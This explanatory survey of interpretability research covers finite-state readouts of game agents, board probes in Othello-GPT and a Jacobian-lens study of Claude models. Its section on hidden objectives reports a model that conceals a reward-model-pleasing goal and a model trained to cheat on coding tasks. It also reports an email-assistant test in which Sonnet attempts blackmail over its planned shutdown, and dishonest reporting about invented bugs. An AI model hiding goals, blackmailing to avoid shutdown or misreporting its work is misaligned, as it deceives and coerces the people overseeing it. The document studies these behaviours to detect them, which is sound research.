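Most agents have no equations built in. Many use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, h, from one step to the next as its memory. At each step the agent uses h to choose an action, then updates h based on what it observes. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) hypothesised in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that such a memory often holds a few discrete concepts, and they looked for a way to expose them.

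They trained a small network to compress h into a code whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, and to rebuild h from the code. They did the same for the observations. Then they inserted both compressors into the agent, trained it a little more where necessary so that it acted as before, and recorded which codes followed which. The result is a finite-state machine, which consists of a list of states with an action for each and a table that gives the next state for each observation. Finally, they merged states that led to the same actions for every series of later observations.

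On three artificial tasks with known answers, each tested with four code sizes, the method recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 cases. The table shows the results for six Atari games, using a code size that gave the best score.

| Game | Agent's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after | Distinct observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
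| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 14 | 88 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

A machine with only one distinct observation can't respond to the screen. The Freeway agent moves up at every step, and the Bowling agent plays a fixed sequence of actions and then repeats part of it. Koul and colleagues say the Bowling pattern isn't obvious from watching the agent play. In Pong, the next state depends only on the current observation, so the Pong agent doesn't need its memory.

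The machines for Breakout and Space Invaders are less faithful, because the compressors rebuilt some rare situations badly. After clearing the first board in Breakout, for example, a player has to press the fire button to continue. The agent does this, but the machine waits until time runs out.

### Clear states without clear meanings

Koul and colleagues didn't try to fully analyse what the Atari states mean. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, comment that the machines reveal things like cycles in an agent's behaviour, but that the states and observations are hard to interpret.

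Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging makes this worse. In the merged Pong and Bowling machines, screens that look quite different to a person led to the same state, because merging preserves the machine's actions but not what the screens depict. The three states in Koul and colleagues' Pong machine correspond to its three actions, so saying that the agent moved left because it was in the "left" state explains nothing.

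Danesh and colleagues instead kept the unmerged machine and simplified only the drawing, for instance by replacing a long chain of states with a single arrow. This left the decision points, which are states where different observations lead to different next states. Their Pong machine had hundreds of states, but its simplified drawing had only one decision point, which the agent reached once per round. They found that the branch taken there depended on the area of the screen around the ball and the tips of the paddles, which seems sensible for playing Pong.

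In fact the screens on either side of the decision were almost identical. The ball starts in a slightly different place in even and odd rounds, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each. When Danesh and colleagues forced the machine to take the same branch every time, it still scored 21. They compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an even number. The temperature determines the route but doesn't affect how good the trip is.

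They could remove every decision point from the machines for all seven Atari games they studied without lowering the scores. Most of the original machines did branch on what was on the screen, but they didn't need to. The Pong agent in this study could therefore play without its observations, whereas Koul and colleagues' Pong agent could play without its memory. Both can be true because the games were deterministic, so a fixed series of actions always led to the same series of screens.

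Observations mattered more in tasks with random starting positions. The simplified machine for balancing a pole had two decision points, and at one of them it switched from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity passed a threshold. A person can see why that rule works. But the lunar lander machines still had 184 and 230 decision points after pruning, and in randomized versions of the Atari games, different rounds led to largely separate sets of states.

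### Grouping situations by what an agent relies on

In *ASAP*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023) try to give each group of situations a meaning from the start by sorting situations according to which input features affect the agent's choice of action. Each group therefore comes with a list of the features that matter in it. They assume the features, such as a car's position and velocity, already have names.

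The method gives each feature a weight g between 0 and 1 and replaces the situation s with a blend of s and a baseline situation:

ŝ = g × s + (1 − g) × baseline

Training keeps the weights g as small as possible while making the agent act on ŝ as it would on s. In a task where a car has to get out of a valley, the baseline is position −0.5 and velocity 0. If the car is at −0.3 with velocity 0.04, and g is 0 for position and 1 for velocity, the agent receives (−0.5, 0.04). If it still accelerates in the same direction as it would from the car's actual state, its choice didn't depend on the difference between −0.3 and −0.5.

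Bekkemoen and Langseth tested the groups by assigning each one a single action and using these fixed actions in place of the agent's choices. In Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, 11 groups scored 458 on average and the agent scored 480. Groups based on similar activations in the agent's network scored only 2. On the car task, the activation-based groups scored −114, the same as the agent, while the other groups scored −133.

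The groups therefore summarise behaviour well in most of these tasks, but they don't show what the agent represents, because the method tests the agent on altered inputs without examining its memory or activations. A weight of zero means only that replacing a feature with its baseline value makes no difference there, so the agent may still use the feature.

The summary includes a diagram of how often each group follows another. These frequencies depend on both the agent and its environment, so a reader may understand the groups without learning why the agent moves between them. Bekkemoen and Langseth also chose the number of groups by hand and left user studies to future work.

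### Reading a board from a sequence model

Language-model-style networks predict the next item in a sequence, and nobody gives them a state to keep. To find out whether such a network represents, say, the position in a board game, researchers usually train a probe on its activations. For each square of an Othello board, a linear probe computes the probability of each possible content k (empty, black or white) as

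p(k) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σⱼ exp(w_j · h + b_j)

where h is now the activation at one layer. Training adjusts the weights w and b to make the correct content more probable and leaves the network unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on games that it hasn't seen.

Suppose one number in h is 1 when an occupied square is black and −1 when it is white, and the probe's weights on that number are 2 for black and −2 for white. For a black disc, the probe's probability of black is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. That probability would be the same if the next layer multiplied the number by zero, so here too an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects.

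Like the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues studied, a flexible probe may also compute the state of the world itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. In Othello, it could work out the board from any activations that preserve the list of moves. Training the same probe on a network with random weights helps to estimate how much of the probe's accuracy comes from its own computation.

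In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Non-linear probes could read the board from its activations far better than from those of an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on a chosen square. The model's predicted moves changed to ones that would be legal on the altered board, so its output depends on the board representation. This happened even for some boards that no real game could produce.

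Linear probes had done badly, and in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the labels were to blame. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Let m be 1 for the player's own disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = m × t

with 1 for black and −1 for white. If m and t are independent and each value is equally common, neither m nor t is correlated with the colour, so a linear probe that receives both can't do better than chance. A probe for m can read it directly. With the new labels linear probes became very accurate, and the researchers could change a disc's owner by adding a suitable direction to the activation. Someone who had tried only "black" and "white" with a linear probe might have concluded that the network had no board.

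In Evans and colleagues' terms, these experiments made Othello-GPT's state readable but not its transitions. They show that the represented board affects which moves the model predicts as legal, but they don't explain how the network computes which discs a move flips.

### Good predictions without a coherent world

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, tests sequence models by checking whether their predictions are consistent with one another. It uses the idea behind merging machine states, that two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. In one experiment, models had to learn a street map from the turns in taxi rides.

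If two routes end at the same corner, a model that has learned the map should allow the same turns after both. Checking only the next turn is a weak test, because many corners allow the same turns and a model could do well by knowing what is usually possible. But if the model allows "left, left, right" after only one of the routes, it isn't treating the two endpoints as the same place.

A model trained on random walks through the city passed for 100% of such pairs when Vafa and colleagues considered only the next turn, but for 50% when they used continuations long enough to tell the map's states apart. The maps they reconstructed from the models' routes also contained streets that don't exist.

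Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to two of Li and colleagues' Othello models, one trained on synthetic games and the other on championship games. Only the model trained on synthetic games recovered the rules of the game by these tests. They also forced detours by replacing a model's chosen move with another legal one. The model trained on synthetic games went on to play almost perfectly legal games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Good players avoid most legal moves, so championship games probably gave the second model little training on what follows a bad move.

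The result for the first model agrees with the earlier evidence from probes and edits. The result for the second shows why the training data matters, since a network of the same design can learn to continue ordinary games without an internal state that stays correct when a game takes an unusual turn. An explanation based on that network's state might be right for most games but wrong for the unusual ones, where someone would want to check it.

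In 2025 Vafa and colleagues reported a similar gap in physics. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force falls to a quarter when the distance to the sun doubles. The formula that best summarised the model's answers was very different from Newton's law, and it changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

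This is weaker evidence about the model's internal state than an edit to its activations would be. The extra training shows which new tasks the model learns easily, but the model could represent something like a force in a form that this training failed to use. The model's orbit predictions don't prove that it represents a force, though, because planets follow regular ellipses and a model can extend an orbit from its shape alone.

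## Experiments on the reportable part of a language model's state

Researchers who probed Othello-GPT first looked for the wrong property, and nobody could train a probe for every subject a language model deals with. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's July 2026 study of its Claude models, uses the words in the model's own vocabulary as the candidates to look for. Gurnee and colleagues look for the part of an activation that makes the model more likely to say particular words, now or later. They then test whether the model also relies on that part when it works something out without saying it.

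The researchers ran most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They borrow ideas from global workspace theory but take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

### From an activation to a ranked list of words

Suppose an experimenter slightly changes h_ℓ,t, the activation at layer ℓ for the token at position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at t and at every later position t′. For tiny changes the effect is proportional to the change, and a matrix called the Jacobian holds the proportions:

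∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Each entry of the Jacobian is the change in one number of the final activation per unit change in one number of the earlier activation. The model's output matrix, W_U, turns a final activation into a score for every token. Multiplying W_U by the Jacobian therefore gives the effect of changes in the earlier activation on each token's score.

In a single text, this effect combines what the activation generally disposes the model to say with whatever that text happens to do with it. To separate the two, Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text:

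J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

Suppose a nudge in one direction raises the score of "eight" by 2 in texts that ask about a spider's legs and has no effect on "eight" in other texts. The same nudge raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in half of all texts. If one text in 200 asks about a spider's legs, the average effect is 0.01 for "eight" and 0.15 for "spider", so the direction stands for "spider".

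The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies this average to an activation and then uses the model's ordinary output step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranked list of words. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token, a direction in the activations at layer ℓ.

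An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and applies the output matrix directly. This works well in the last few layers but less well in earlier ones, where the model represents things in different coordinates. Another method, the tuned lens, fits a matrix for each layer to match the model's eventual output. On problems with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step.

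In one of three commentaries that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains that a fitted matrix picks up whatever the model usually goes on to compute from an activation, while a tiny change to the activation doesn't set off that further computation. He also says it helps to count later words because, for example, a model that processes "Michael Jordan" retrieves facts like "basketball" that are unlikely to be the next word but may matter several words later. By his reading of the comparisons, counting later words accounts for most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens.

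### The J-space and the swap

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so weighted sums of J-lens vectors could rebuild any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space at a layer as all weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. Any activation then splits into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

To test whether a concept matters, they swap it for another. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for the source and target words. The swap first finds how much of each vector the activation contains and then exchanges the two amounts:

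c = V†h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V† is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the weights that best rebuild h from the two vectors, and σ swaps those weights. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", and the activation is (3.3, 0.4, 2). The weights are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant". Swapping them changes the activation to (2.3, 2.4, 2). The last number stays the same because both vectors have 0 in that position.

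The pseudoinverse matters because J-lens vectors overlap. Multiplying the activation by the "ant" vector alone would give 2.3, mostly because that vector points partly in the same direction as the "spider" vector.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but they found it in the middle layers with the J-lens. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal state at every position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

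### Naming a concept and holding it in mind

In a simpler test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the model answered "Soccer", and swapping it for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials, although it was never among the top ten before the swap.

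This success partly follows from the method, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues therefore made a second vector for each concept without the J-lens, by recording the activation after a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into its J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space parts put the new word in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

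The J-space part carried a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, and at its natural size it is about a quarter as long as the rest. The researchers scaled both parts to the same size before swapping them. The test therefore shows that the J-space part affects reports much more than the rest does at equal size, but it doesn't directly show how much each part contributes in normal use.

In another test, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it what it detected. They added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model was reading the question. The model said "lightning" only at the point in its answer where it named the thought. If the vector had simply forced the model to say the word, it would probably have done so sooner.

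The model can also put a concept into the J-space on request. Gurnee and colleagues told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens listed "nine" in some of the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote only the sentence. A concept appeared most often when they told the model to think about it, less often when they told it to ignore it, and least often when they gave no instruction.

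### Unspoken steps in reasoning

The spider and ant example is one of 50 two-step questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the unspoken middle step with a random alternative of the same kind and checked whether the answer matching the alternative became the model's first choice. It did in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17%. If swapping the "spider" vector worked only because the vector contained some "8", which would change the answer directly, the two swaps should have worked at the same depth.

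Nanda considers a related alternative, in which a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne might activate a general "Frenchness". The model would then combine this with "capital city" to get Paris, without first identifying the country as France. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same layers. He thinks this alternative is unlikely for Claude because the two swaps work at different depths.

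The researchers repeated the split test on 90 two-step questions. They built a representation of each middle step from other prompts that imply it, again without the J-lens, and divided it into its J-space part and the rest. The table compares the results with those of the naming test. For the last row, they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values while swapping the rest.

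| What they swapped | Naming: new word in top five | Two-step question: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Rest of the concept, J-space held fixed | no effect | 6% |

The 28% would count against the claim that the answer depends mainly on the J-space if it hadn't fallen to 6% when the concept couldn't re-enter the J-space. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from later layers that use the rest of the representation to rebuild the concept in the J-space. This makes the J-space part a main route to the answer, even though it typically accounts for only 10 to 15% of the representation's variance.

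Other examples involve planning and translation. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" at every position changed "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. In another case, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese. The J-lens listed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, and swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese character for "long".

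In a calculation with several steps, the order of the readings matters too. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 gives the right answer, 49. The J-lens put 21 at the top of its ranking about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Nanda found this especially persuasive because the numbers appear in the order the calculation requires. The readings show that the model has each number available in turn, but not how it gets from 21 to 42.

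### One concept, many uses

If a shared workspace exists, the same concept should be available to many parts of the computation. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for France's capital, language and continent, among other things, and made the same swap from France to China each time. The answers changed to those for China.

They ran this test on countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each category and 12 pairs of concepts per question. The swap put the right new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the swap's strength raised the total to 101. The swap worked best on countries and worst on number words, and it failed more often when the original concept had been weak in the J-lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the tokens for those numbers.

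In the model's middle layers, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time also amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Attention heads, which move information between positions, differ in how faithfully they copy J-lens vectors. Switching off the 1% that copy them most faithfully reduced reports of implanted thoughts from 54% to 9% of trials, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce these reports.

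In another commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish a privileged set of representations from a unified stream. Representations in a set might reach the output by many unrelated routes, while those in a stream would share mechanisms, compete for limited room, and affect what enters next. Butlin and colleagues think the evidence is strong for a set but incomplete for a stream. The J-lens selects vectors for their large effects on the output, so their wide effects inside the model aren't surprising.

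A privileged set may be enough to explain a particular answer. If swapping "spider" changes the number of legs in the model's answer, that result holds whether or not "spider" and "France" share machinery. The distinction matters more for treating the J-space as a complete record of what the model is considering.

### Tasks that bypass the J-space

A concept can be in the J-space without affecting what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model different tasks about a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question.

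| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | yes | yes |

Over eight passages, the first two kinds of answer followed the swap nearly every time and the other two hardly changed, although "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four tasks. The swap shows that some representation of the language other than "Spanish" in the J-space must have been guiding the continuation. Someone who only read the list might have wrongly concluded that the model continued in Spanish because its J-space contained "Spanish".

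In other cases the information doesn't enter the J-space until a task calls for it. To continue a passage with lines of similar length, the model has to track how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the J-lens while it did this, and swapping any number in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. But when the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of that number, the swap changed "F" to "S", although the model never wrote the number.

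According to Gurnee and colleagues, a language model uses the J-space for flexible reasoning and reports, while automatic processing bypasses it. This fits their examples, but they have no rule that predicts whether a new task will be flexible or automatic. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined in a language model as not depending on the J-space. Under that definition, finding that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would not test the theory. A test would need an independent way to classify tasks in advance.

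### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed the J-space's strongest contents, whatever they were. At each position across a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each. They did not remove the vectors for words the model was already likely to say next, so that they wouldn't simply delete the answer.

Doing this across the widest band of layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from almost perfect to near zero. On ordinary text, the model's next-word predictions usually changed much less. The predictions that changed often depended on something the model had inferred from context, such as the topic of a medical paper or the nationality of the botanist in a plant's scientific name.

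They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. Removing the J-space's top contents hardly affected how well the model answered multiple-choice questions, classified sentiment, judged grammar, found the odd one out or extracted answers from a passage. But it did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, recalling trivia, answering two-step questions, translating and writing sonnets.

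On school mathematics problems, the ablation hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally. Part of the explanation for an answer may therefore be in the written steps and not in the activations at the final position, where someone reading the model's state might look for it.

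### Small variance and coverage

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in any layer, but as the first section explained, this share doesn't measure its coverage. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, a and b, with variances of 1 and 99, and a score equals 10a + 0.1b. Although a carries only 1% of the activation's variance, it contributes 100 to the variance of the score, while b contributes 0.99. A small part of an activation can therefore account for almost all the variation in an output, in this case about 99%.

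The J-space has high coverage when the model names the language of a passage and very low coverage when it continues that passage. For most words of ordinary text, much of what determines the next word seems to lie outside the J-space. A single coverage percentage for the whole model wouldn't be very useful, since coverage depends on the question someone wants answered.

Even on two-step questions, coverage is hard to calculate from the swaps. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. In the other 39%, the model may have found the answer by another route, or the vectors may have poorly approximated the concepts it was using. The success rate doesn't show which of these happened.

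Gurnee and colleagues estimate that a median of about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once in the middle layers, because beyond that number, adding more reconstructs the activation no better than adding random directions. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory inspired the study, note that human working memory holds only three or four items, and suspect that several tokens often describe a single thing. The J-space would then hold fewer things than it has active vectors.

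Experiments with word lists support this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared anywhere in the middle layers at a given moment, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words were related, almost all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few, including words it had yet to read. The model was presumably representing the category "animals" through the names of many animals. A name that appears in the lens is therefore not necessarily a separate thought, or even something from the prompt.

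Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence of ignition, the all-or-none activation that marks entry into the human workspace. Later experiments mixed the representations of two countries in a sentence like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country's representation or the other's and switched abruptly between them.

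They consider this result encouraging but point to large differences from the brain. The brain sustains its workspace with feedback loops, which a transformer doesn't have within a single pass. According to their theory, a workspace should also have specialised neurons, but the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model. These differences matter for the comparison with human consciousness but have little bearing on whether "spider" helps to explain the answer 8.

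### Readings from models with hidden objectives

Reading the J-space would be most useful when a model's output gives no sign of what is driving it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on a model that an earlier team had trained to cater to supposed biases in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model had also learned to hide this objective from users.

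They applied the J-lens at the start of the model's answers. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, or when they used the logit lens at the same positions. Nanda was very impressed because many researchers had taken a while to discover this objective. But he points out that narrow training can make a model represent the subject of that training all the time, so a real model with a less artificial objective might be harder to read.

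A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When researchers asked it to write an ordinary function that checks credit-card numbers, its J-space at the start of the answer contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". The signal was strongest at the word "I", which they had forced the answer to begin with. A model without the special training had words like "code" and "request" there instead.

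The suspicious words were already common after the model trained on documents about cheating, before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They may therefore reflect the subject of those documents as well as any disposition to deceive. They distinguish the altered models from the original, but they don't show that a model was about to cheat on a particular request.

In another test in the study, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. As the model read the emails, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed 28 words and word fragments related to tests and fiction from the J-space. With these removed, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

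Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test was one reason the model behaved well, but not the only one, since it still refused in most runs. Nanda thinks an effect of this kind probably exists but offers a more mundane explanation for some of it. The removal may stop the model from writing "this is a test" in its reasoning, and the missing sentence could affect what it does next. A swap that changes a single unspoken step avoids this problem because the model doesn't write anything in between.

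A training experiment also tested the connection. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only to write good reflections. They then evaluated it without asking it to reflect. In cases where a software agent had invented a bug, the model's average dishonesty score when reporting on the work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 is a full admission.

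Words like "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the trained model's J-space. Removing 176 such words raised its score back to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model's score at 0.25. This is good evidence that what the model learned to say in one situation affected what it did silently in another, through concepts that recognizable words can name.

On a second benchmark, about deceptive instructions in role-plays, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the related words raised it to 0.23. The removal also worsened the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the increase in the trained model may be damage unrelated to undoing its training.

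### What a list of single words leaves out

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can directly name only concepts that fit into a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. A concept with no short name may be spread across many words or not appear recognisably. Gurnee and colleagues have methods for longer phrases but expect these could be improved.

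The list also doesn't record how concepts fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" are easy to connect, but "red", "blue", "cup" and "plate" don't show which object is red. This is the same problem as with the two cyclists in the first section. The model may represent those connections in a way the J-lens can't detect.

Most J-lens readings in roughly the first third of the layers are noise, and even in the middle layers the top words sometimes have no apparent connection to the text. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are errors in the method, concepts without a name, or meaningful contents that people fail to recognise, and they haven't measured how often this happens. Choosing only the readable examples could make the J-lens look more reliable than it is.

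Researchers also haven't found how a concept enters the J-space. Asking the model about the length of a line brings the number into the J-space, but nobody has traced which parts of the model move it there. A J-space reading can therefore show that the model has concluded "dangerous" without showing why.

Because of these gaps, failing to find something with the J-lens is poor evidence that it is absent. A harmful plan could lack a single-word name, or training could make the behaviour automatic enough to bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend the method as one check among several. Nanda expects it to produce many false positives and to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses about strange behaviour than for confirming them.

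### An independent replication

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, whose weights outsiders can't examine. Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several experiments on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. They worked from an advance draft and computed the average Jacobian from 25 prompts instead of 1,000. The original comparisons had suggested that even ten prompts work almost as well.

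| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model is about to name | weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | moderate success |
| Finding distinct blocks of layers | similar blocks, but less clean |
| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | swapping the answer worked better than swapping the middle step |
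| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | did not replicate |

Nanda says that he replicated the core claims and found compelling evidence of a "cognitive space" that holds intermediate results. The two-step result is an important exception. Changing the middle step changed Qwen's answers, but changing the final answer directly always worked better, so this test doesn't establish that Qwen was using the middle step. He suspects that the questions were too easy and contained pairs like France and Paris, whose representations are related in a simple way. In Claude, by contrast, swapping the middle step had worked at earlier layers.

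He attributes the failures on rhymes and arithmetic to possible mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. Both are plausible, since the steps of a calculation can't be found in a model that can't do it. Still, rhymes and arithmetic were among the original study's clearest examples of silent planning and reasoning. The replication is good evidence that another model has readable, influential concepts, but much weaker evidence for the detailed account of how they take part in several steps of reasoning.

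Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase, such as "what does it mean". Four such tokens appeared after ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and lines of poetry. In one poetry example, "song" or "poem" appeared shortly after them. When the team pushed the activations away from the four phrase tokens, the model more often missed a pun or stopped rhyming. For instance, it responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with advice about nutrition.

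Nanda thinks the tokens may mark a decision to work out what kind of text the model is reading. If so, the J-lens can sometimes find a step the model is about to carry out, as well as what it is thinking about. He calls the finding preliminary. The tokens could instead be a sign of confusion, and ablating them had little effect, although pushing the activations in the opposite direction did have one. Such a push can damage a model in other ways, but his team tried to allow for this by counting only coherent, on-topic answers.

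### From words to images

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the method to models that answer questions about images. These models have a vision encoder, which processes small patches of the image, and a language decoder, which combines the results with the question. Huang and Wang computed an average Jacobian for each part, measuring its effect on the decoder's final activations. This let them read both parts in the same vocabulary, so they could look for "bicycle" in an image patch and again just before the model answered.

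Huang and Wang had to make two changes. They give image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight when averaging the decoder's Jacobian, because images usually produce many more tokens than questions do. They also subtract the average activation for a set of ordinary photographs before reading an image. Without this step, the same uninformative words tend to come first for every picture, and the object's name ends up far down the list.

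They also represent a concept with a set of tokens instead of one. In one model's vocabulary, "bicycle" is a single token after a space but otherwise splits into "b" and "icycle", so a reading based on one token can depend on spelling. Their swaps generally had stronger effects as they added more tokens for a concept. This supports the suspicion that single-token vectors capture only part of what a model represents.

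Huang and Wang found that the question affects which visual concepts are readable in the decoder, and that swapping those concepts can redirect answers that take several steps of reasoning. They saw similar patterns across several model families, although the models organised the information differently. When they trained a model to connect images with language, concepts became readable early in training, but the ability to make the ones relevant to the question more prominent developed reliably only later.

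## Tests of internal states described in words

The J-lens lists single words, and a person has to work out how they fit together, whereas a sentence could state the connection. Researchers can get sentences about a model's internal state by asking the model itself or by training a second model to describe its activations. Either way, a language model writes the description, which will be fluent and sensible whether or not it is true. To judge it, researchers have to compare it with something they know about the state from another source. The easiest way to get that knowledge is to plant a concept, fact or goal in the model first.

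### A wrong account of a correct sum

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced the internal features that led to its answer. Some features computed the approximate sum. Others computed the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

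The model's account looks right because the method taught in school also gives 95. The model presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add separately. The researchers noticed the mismatch only because they had traced the computation, which takes a lot of work for each prompt. Planting a concept in the model takes much less effort and gives them a known answer to check its account against.

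### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can report a planted concept. Lindsey made a vector v_word for each of 50 words, much as Gurnee and colleagues did for "rugby", by subtracting the average activation for other words from the activation for that word. Lindsey then told the model that an experimenter might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. In injection trials, the model's activation at one layer became

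h_new = h + s × v_word

where s is the strength of the injection. In control trials, Lindsey asked the same question and injected nothing.

The model succeeded only if it answered coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong, as the model did in one answer.

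| Models | Success on injection trials | False alarms on control trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | about 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Other released Claude models | lower | 0 in 100 |
| Variants trained to avoid refusing | above the false-alarm rate in some | high in some |
| Models before post-training | no higher than the false-alarm rate | fairly high |

The 20% figure is for the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and the best injection strength. The model often missed weaker injections, and stronger ones made it ramble about the concept. Sometimes the model denied noticing a concept that still affected its answer. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

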